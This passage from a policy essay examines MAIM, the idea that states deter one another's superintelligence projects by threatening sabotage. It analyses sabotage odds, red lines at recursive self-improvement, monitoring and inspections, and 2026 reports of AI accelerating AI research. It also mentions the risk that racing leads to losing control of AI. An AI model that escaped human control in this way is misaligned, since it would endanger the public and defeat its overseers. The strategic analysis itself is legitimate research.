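Sabotage that destroys only the AI project keeps C low. Rehman and his colleagues, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, argue that giving up the project voluntarily would hurt a state about as much as losing it to an attack. C would then be close to zero, and only the certainty of failure would deter. This goes too far, because a government that stays out can spend the money on something else. But a low C does weaken deterrence. As Mueller notes about attackers, even a tiny chance of success may be worth taking if they risk little by trying.

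A state can also try again after sabotage. Suppose sabotage stops each attempt with a probability of 80 percent, and the state gains 100 from a success and loses 10 from a failure. Each attempt is then worth 12 on average, so the state keeps trying, and it has about a 49 percent chance of at least one success in three attempts.

If rivals can't make sabotage more reliable, they have to raise C. They can do this by threatening power stations, military bases or a wider war, which is deterrence by punishment. MIRI says MAIM would have to move in this direction, and the 2025 paper's escalation ladder already has hostilities beyond AI as its top rung. Deterrence by punishment is usually less stable than deterrence by denial and more likely to escalate.

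Bigger threats are also harder to believe. Suppose the rival threatens 90 in damage on top of the 10, but the racing state sees only a one-in-five chance that the rival would follow through. The expected loss is then 28 instead of 100, and sabotage has to work more than 78 percent of the time.

The calculation changes again if winning is dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that a race increases the risk of catastrophe for everyone, including the likely winner. If winning brings a 70 percent chance of gaining 100 and a 30 percent chance of losing control of the AI, which counts as a loss of 100, then G falls to 40. With C at 10, the required reliability drops from 91 percent to 80 percent. Leaders who dislike gambling with their country's survival might give up at an even lower reliability.

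Fear of the rival has the opposite effect. Staying out is worth zero only if nothing bad follows from it. If the rival would win if the state stays out, and the state would lose 100 as a result, then success both gains 100 and prevents a loss of 100, so the threshold rises to about 95 percent. Deterrence therefore has to be mutual, because a government can safely hold back only if it trusts that its rival's project would fail too.

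### An equilibrium that nobody should want

Game theorists call a set of choices an equilibrium if neither player can do better by changing course alone. An equilibrium need not be peaceful. In the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example, both players would be better off if both cooperated, but each does better by defecting whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give a version for the AI race, though they dispute that the real race has this structure. If both states hold back, each gets 3 points, and if both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Both therefore race and end up with 2.

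In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), Philip Root of RAND begins with a similar game between the United States and China, in which mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. This result supports the prediction that states would sabotage one another's AI projects. It gives less support to the hope that the threat of sabotage alone would restrain them, because in this equilibrium both states carry out the sabotage.

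Crisis stability, by contrast, depends on whether either side gains by striking first. In the 1950s, two vulnerable bomber forces could have been in an equilibrium where each side's best choice was to attack. In Root's game, adding the possibility of preemptive strikes worsens strategic instability. So does adding decisive new "wonder weapons" or, more surprisingly, repeated play, which makes cooperation easier in many games. The only addition that could help is accumulating dangers that both countries share, such as misuse of AI or loss of control over it.

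Under MAIM, a state that suspects its rival is close to superintelligence faces pressure to strike early, because it may have only a short time in which sabotage is still possible. If the rival knows this, it has reason to hurry, hide its work or disable the saboteur's forces first. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race itself creates these pressures and would do so without MAIM. This is a fair but limited reply, and their case then depends on the stabilising measures they recommend, including the one that critics at RAND most clearly reject.

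### Are datacentres more like cities or silos?

That measure is restraint in fortifying datacentres, modelled on the old limits on missile defence. Hendrycks and Khoja write that if a rival hardened its AI projects and refused to negotiate, other states would have "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions.

Mazarr proposes nearly the opposite under the name Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also collect better intelligence, keep up in AI, and above all make its AI infrastructure harder to damage by dispersing, hiding, hardening and duplicating it. Mazarr sees this resilience as the counterpart of guaranteed retaliation, because an attacker could not expect to get away with a strike.

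*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also takes inspiration from what stabilized the nuclear rivalry. The strategy would make the American AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. It aims only to avoid disaster however the AI race unfolds, not to win the race or slow it down.

Supporters of MAIM and of the RAND strategies can both cite the Cold War, because MAD called for exposed cities and protected missiles. MAIM would leave datacentres exposed like cities, while the RAND strategies would protect them like missile silos. Neither comparison fits well. Hardening a datacentre removes a reason to attack it, as with a silo, but also makes it harder for a rival to stop the work inside.

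Mueller argues that most protective measures give their owner little offensive power and so should cause little alarm. This seems right for spare sites, backup power and better cybersecurity at ordinary datacentres. It is less convincing for a buried facility where AI systems are designing their successors, because the rival fears the project itself. Mueller acknowledges that a state can't maximise both protection, to deter attacks, and vulnerability, to reassure rivals.

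Both approaches face practical obstacles. Protection is expensive, most of the cost is upfront, and an attacker can look for whatever remains exposed. Deliberate vulnerability would be hard to arrange in the United States, where several private companies own a large AI industry with considerable built-in redundancy.

The choice depends partly on how fast AI advances. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so that no country gains absolute power in a single moment. In that case, countries would have little reason to risk sabotage. If a country instead pulled far ahead within months, protecting its rival's datacentres would not close the gap. Frelinger and Mueller's countermeasures might help if the weaker side could develop them in time.

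Wildeford and Delaney describe a more confrontational option, in which Washington would harden AI projects, conceal their progress, and promise massive retaliation for any attack on them. They call it risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM would be without firm agreements on red lines and escalation. It would keep an American victory possible, which is what would worry China.

Even if governments agreed to leave their projects exposed, they would have to decide how much security to keep. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that it would have to be strong enough to keep the technology from non-state groups, yet weak enough for rival states to observe the work and sabotage it. That range may be narrow, because criminals and intelligence services can exploit many of the same weaknesses.

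## Thresholds and visibility: knowing when a rival has gone too far

Sabotage can deter only if governments know when they would use it. They need a red line, which is a threshold that triggers the threatened response when a rival crosses it. They also need observability, a reliable view of what a rival is doing and how far it has progressed. Both are necessary because a government can't enforce a red line if it can't detect a crossing, and even close monitoring won't settle which activities should trigger sabotage.

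MAD largely avoided both difficulties because, as Wildeford and Delaney point out, a state can tolerate a rival's missiles and retaliate only once the rival launches them. A launch is unmistakable and usually visible in time to react, although Cold War warning systems could raise false alarms.

MAIM moves the threshold back to the development of the technology, where nuclear history is less encouraging. In the days and weeks after the Soviet Union secretly tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, British and American weather aircraft collected radioactive samples on paper filters. Iskander Rehman, writing for the Modern War Institute, notes that some senior American officials still refused to believe the test had happened until they saw further intelligence. He doubts that the first superintelligence will leave a comparable trace. The samples also revealed the bomb only after it had been built.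 That was soon enough for a policy of retaliation, but a government planning sabotage would have needed to know much earlier.

### The proposed line

Hendrycks's main candidate for a red line is the intelligence recursion, fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their successors. In a post that MIRI quotes, he describes thousands of AIs doing this work. He says it would probably take months and that rivals could detect and disrupt it. The danger is that a recursion could turn a small lead into a large one. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on the prospect of a decade's research in a year. At that pace, a six-month head start would be worth five years of ordinary progress.

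Other possible thresholds are less settled. The 2025 paper's appendix also lists sophisticated cyberattacks and expert-level virology as critical capabilities. But when Kevin Frazier suggested in the Lawfare interview that superhuman ability in either field would be enough to trigger MAIM, Hendrycks answered, "it would depend".

David Abecassis of MIRI thinks drawing the line at recursion is too late. A company whose AI systems can already write software on their own may be only a short step from a decisive advantage, leaving rivals almost no time to notice and respond. A state can also approach the line in small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack, which strategists call salami slicing. Suppose AI has already doubled the pace of a company's research, and the pace rises another 10 percent each month. Although no month looks very different from the one before, after a year the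 company is working at more than six times its original pace.

A company could also develop a model that can automate AI research without aiming to. A model that is better at programming is probably better at AI research too, so a line that blocked the dangerous ability would also block ordinary commercial progress. Developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and its abilities can keep growing after training as engineers refine it and give it better tools.

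Delaney adds that superintelligence has no discrete threshold, because the danger to China lies in the gap between its AI and America's. A line based on that gap moves whenever either side speeds up or slows down. China might find an American project intolerable because Chinese research had stalled, even if the Americans had done nothing new.

### How sharp the line looks in late 2026

The leading laboratories now offer a test of these objections because they have automated much, but not all, of their research. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In one project, Claude agents worked on how a weaker AI model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed about 23 percent of a measured performance gap in a week.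 The agents closed 97 percent in 800 cumulative hours and designed every experiment themselves, although people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

People still make most of the choices about research direction. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction and asked its models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, acting as judge, preferred the best model's suggestion to the human's in 64 percent of these cases. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20 percent of the time. On full recursive self-improvement, Anthropic says, "We are not there yet". OpenAI is in a similar position. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes a system that can do several days of well-defined research under human direction. OpenAI hopes to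 have a fully fledged automated researcher by March 2028.

By Hendrycks's definition, then, neither company has crossed the line. But AI is already speeding up research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent months investigating Anthropic with deep access to the company. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. The plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times.

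Anthropic's own threshold for dramatic acceleration is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. In November 2026 the company said in a filing for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, interprets METR's report as showing that Anthropic had already met it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, had earlier called recursive self-improvement "a present phenomenon", in a remark quoted in Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion*.

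Some of this disagreement is about definitions. Hubinger was speaking of self-improvement "in the broadest sense", Anthropic's threshold concerns the speed of progress, and Hendrycks's concerns who does the work. But progress is also hard to measure. With a range of 1.3 to 3, even investigators whom the company had let in could not be sure that progress had passed a threshold of 2, and a foreign intelligence service would have much less evidence.

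Hendrycks's threshold is less precise than the word "fully" makes it seem. A company could stay below it by having a few people approve experiments, yet work almost as fast as one that had fully automated the work. Anthropic expects acceleration to compound even if people still set the direction.

### Does the line have to be sharp?

Hendrycks and Khoja deny that deterrence needs a precise line. They cite the American threat of nuclear retaliation for severe cyberattacks, which has no exact trigger, and laws that constrain people despite relying on words such as "reasonable". They think tax law, which tries to avoid such words, is unusually fragile. They accept that "AGI" is too poorly defined to work as a threshold, and they expect continuing talks between governments to clarify what each would tolerate.

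This answers the complaint about vagueness better than the complaint about visibility. Everyone notices when a power grid goes down, even if the response is uncertain. Washington and Beijing have no judge who can hear evidence from both sides after the event and make a ruling on what was reasonable that both must accept. They would also have to decide before the harm occurred.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections a recursion takes months to years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals plenty of time to respond. The evidence from 2026 fits this so far, since a doubling of pace is far short of an explosion. But a slower recursion is also easier to mistake for ordinary progress, so rivals may find it harder to say when it began.

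Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at advanced chip fabrication or at the concentration of computing power in large datacentres, both of which rivals could monitor far more easily. Such a line would also forbid far more, because it is meant to prevent advanced AI altogether, and Abecassis accepts that this would delay some of the benefits. Both countries already have large datacentres, so a strict limit would require them to give something up, and persuading a state to do that is usually harder than persuading it not to begin. Hendrycks and Khoja leave room for a compromise in which inspections set up to monitor recursion could help enforce earlier lines if recursion proves too late.

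### What a rival could see

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Jason Ross Arnold, AI Frontiers, 2025) describes four obstacles to observing a rival's progress in AI. One is that chips, datacentres and computing power, which outsiders can count most easily, are imperfect guides to progress, because better algorithms, new architectures and more efficient use of data may matter just as much. Arnold's example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that cost considerably less to develop than the leading American models and needed much less infrastructure. It surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations.

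In 2025, Wildeford and Delaney estimated that Chinese models were about six months behind American ones. A gap that small gives either country less reason to attack, provided it stays small. But outsiders can directly compare only released models, while MAIM depends on what a laboratory is running internally.

A breakthrough might also happen faster than rivals could detect it. Arnold cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scenario of a takeoff lasting minutes, hours or days. A government that saw signs of a takeoff could wait for better evidence and risk falling permanently behind, or attack at once and risk starting a war over a false alarm. Each side would know that the other faced this choice, which recreates Schelling's reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

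AI development is also dispersed. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories developing frontier models, each decentralised to some degree, and several more in allied European countries. China may find monitoring easier, because American laboratories guard their secrets poorly and Chinese ones are probably much harder to infiltrate. But leading Chinese firms increasingly release their models openly, so Americans can examine them. According to the 2025 paper, AI-assisted verification should help if AI development eventually needs less centralisation. Arnold replies that these tools might not exist until AI has already passed the critical thresholds.

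The remaining obstacle Arnold raises is that an agent who can find out how far a laboratory has got may also be able to copy its work, and the laboratory's government can't easily tell which the agent came for. A comment defending the 2025 paper, posted under Wildeford and Delaney's article, treats stealing a model as a kind of maiming attack, because it narrows the gap between rivals. An intrusion might therefore be monitoring, theft or the start of sabotage. Arnold also expects states that fear sabotage to spread false information understating their progress.

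In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that military and civilian AI are so alike, and AI is so deeply embedded in both sectors, that nobody could verify limits on it without exposing military and commercial secrets. Nuclear inspections are easier because a visit to a power plant reveals little about a country's conventional forces. Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable, for example by requiring distinct hardware. That might help with autonomous drones, but it would help less with a recursion inside a commercial laboratory, which need not involve a weapon.

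Vaynman and Volpe are more hopeful about detecting breakthroughs, which they expect companies to publicise for commercial reasons. Events in 2026 partly support them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), for instance, gives figures on the company's internal use of AI agents, the code they change and the experiments its researchers run. But a company can stop publishing these figures at any time, and probably would if its government thought they might provoke an attack.

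Sarah Kreps considers ambiguity a greater danger than the arrival of powerful AI. Between 1945 and 1962, she notes, deep uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union led to repeated crises, including over Berlin and Cuba. She concludes that faster AI development could be safer, provided that rivals can track it. Her argument depends largely on this condition, because fast development in secret would shorten the period of uncertainty but give governments less time to interpret what they saw. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, also warns that racing encourages developers to cut corners on safety.

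### How often would an alarm be right?

Even a good intelligence service's alarms would often be wrong if recursions were rare. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance a rival has begun one. The service detects a real recursion 90 percent of the time, and raises a false alarm 5 percent of the time when there isn't one. In 1,000 such situations, 20 would involve a real recursion, and 18 of those would set off an alarm. The other 980 would produce 49 false alarms. Only 18 of the 67 alarms, or about 27 percent, would be right.

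Catching every real recursion would raise the chance that an alarm is right only from 27 percent to 29 percent. Cutting false alarms from 5 percent to 1 percent would raise it from 27 percent to about 65 percent, and a second alarm from an independent source would raise it from 27 percent to about 87 percent. But waiting for a second alarm takes time, and two agencies studying the same satellite pictures are not independent.

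A government's response to an alarm that has a 27 percent chance of being right depends on how much harm it expects from a rival's recursion. Suppose that an attack would certainly work but would bring retaliation that does the attacker 30 units of harm, and that leaving a real recursion alone would do 100. The expected harm from waiting is then 27, so the government waits. If it believes that domination by its rival would do 200 units of harm, the expected harm from waiting is 54 and it attacks, even though nearly three-quarters of such attacks would hit a project that was not a recursion.

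Mazarr, Rehman and Karl Mueller warned of this kind of instability in an earlier essay that Mazarr quotes. Each side would watch the other's AI development "with an intensity verging on paranoia", which could create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Hendrycks and Khoja again blame the race itself rather than MAIM. They are right about the fear but less convincing about the response, because MAIM encourages governments to prepare sabotage in advance, and a government with an attack ready can act on a false alarm more quickly. The best defence of those preparations is that they include mild options, so a mistaken attack might set the rival's training back a few days rather than destroy a datacentre.

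### Winning inspections and learning from them

Inspections could reduce false alarms. The 2025 paper argues that the threat of a maiming attack would give states the leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat but needs a credible threat to get inspections. A state could avoid this problem by threatening targets with no clear link to dangerous AI. He considers that unprecedented, expects states to resist it as blackmail, and would closely scrutinise any openness it produced.

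Hendrycks and Khoja describe deterrence as beginning with the espionage and sabotage that states can already carry out, which creates pressure that gives them a reason to accept inspections. The argument works if rough information is enough to start with. A government can find a very large datacentre without an inspector's help, so it could threaten to act if its rival refused to let inspectors in. A refusal would be easy to see, but it would be weak evidence of a recursion, because a company with nothing dangerous inside might still want to protect its trade secrets.

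It is also unclear how much inspectors could establish. Hendrycks and Khoja mention location verification and AI-assisted datacentre inspections, and call the work on them since the 2025 paper "early yet promising". Kreps adds tracking computing power, auditing hardware and monitoring energy use. Most of these methods check hardware, so they could help show where a large computing cluster is and how heavily its owner is using it, but whether it is running a recursion depends on what the computers are working on and whether people are directing the work. Anthropic considers even detection, a lower standard than verification, much harder for AI than for other technologies, because training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos and the inputs to training have many other uses.

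Even with Anthropic's cooperation, METR's months-long investigation of the company left a wide range of uncertainty about how much faster research had become. A rival government testing the public version of Anthropic's Fable 5 could also underestimate what the company can do internally, because the model is limited on advanced AI research tasks as a safety measure. R&D World describes a research team that could not fully test the model for this reason.

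Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, and it plans to help build the systems this would require. It cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as evidence that rivals can verify limits on a complex technology, but adds that such arrangements took decades to develop. Hendrycks and Khoja expect MAIM to last "some years", which may be too short if verification takes about as long to develop for AI.
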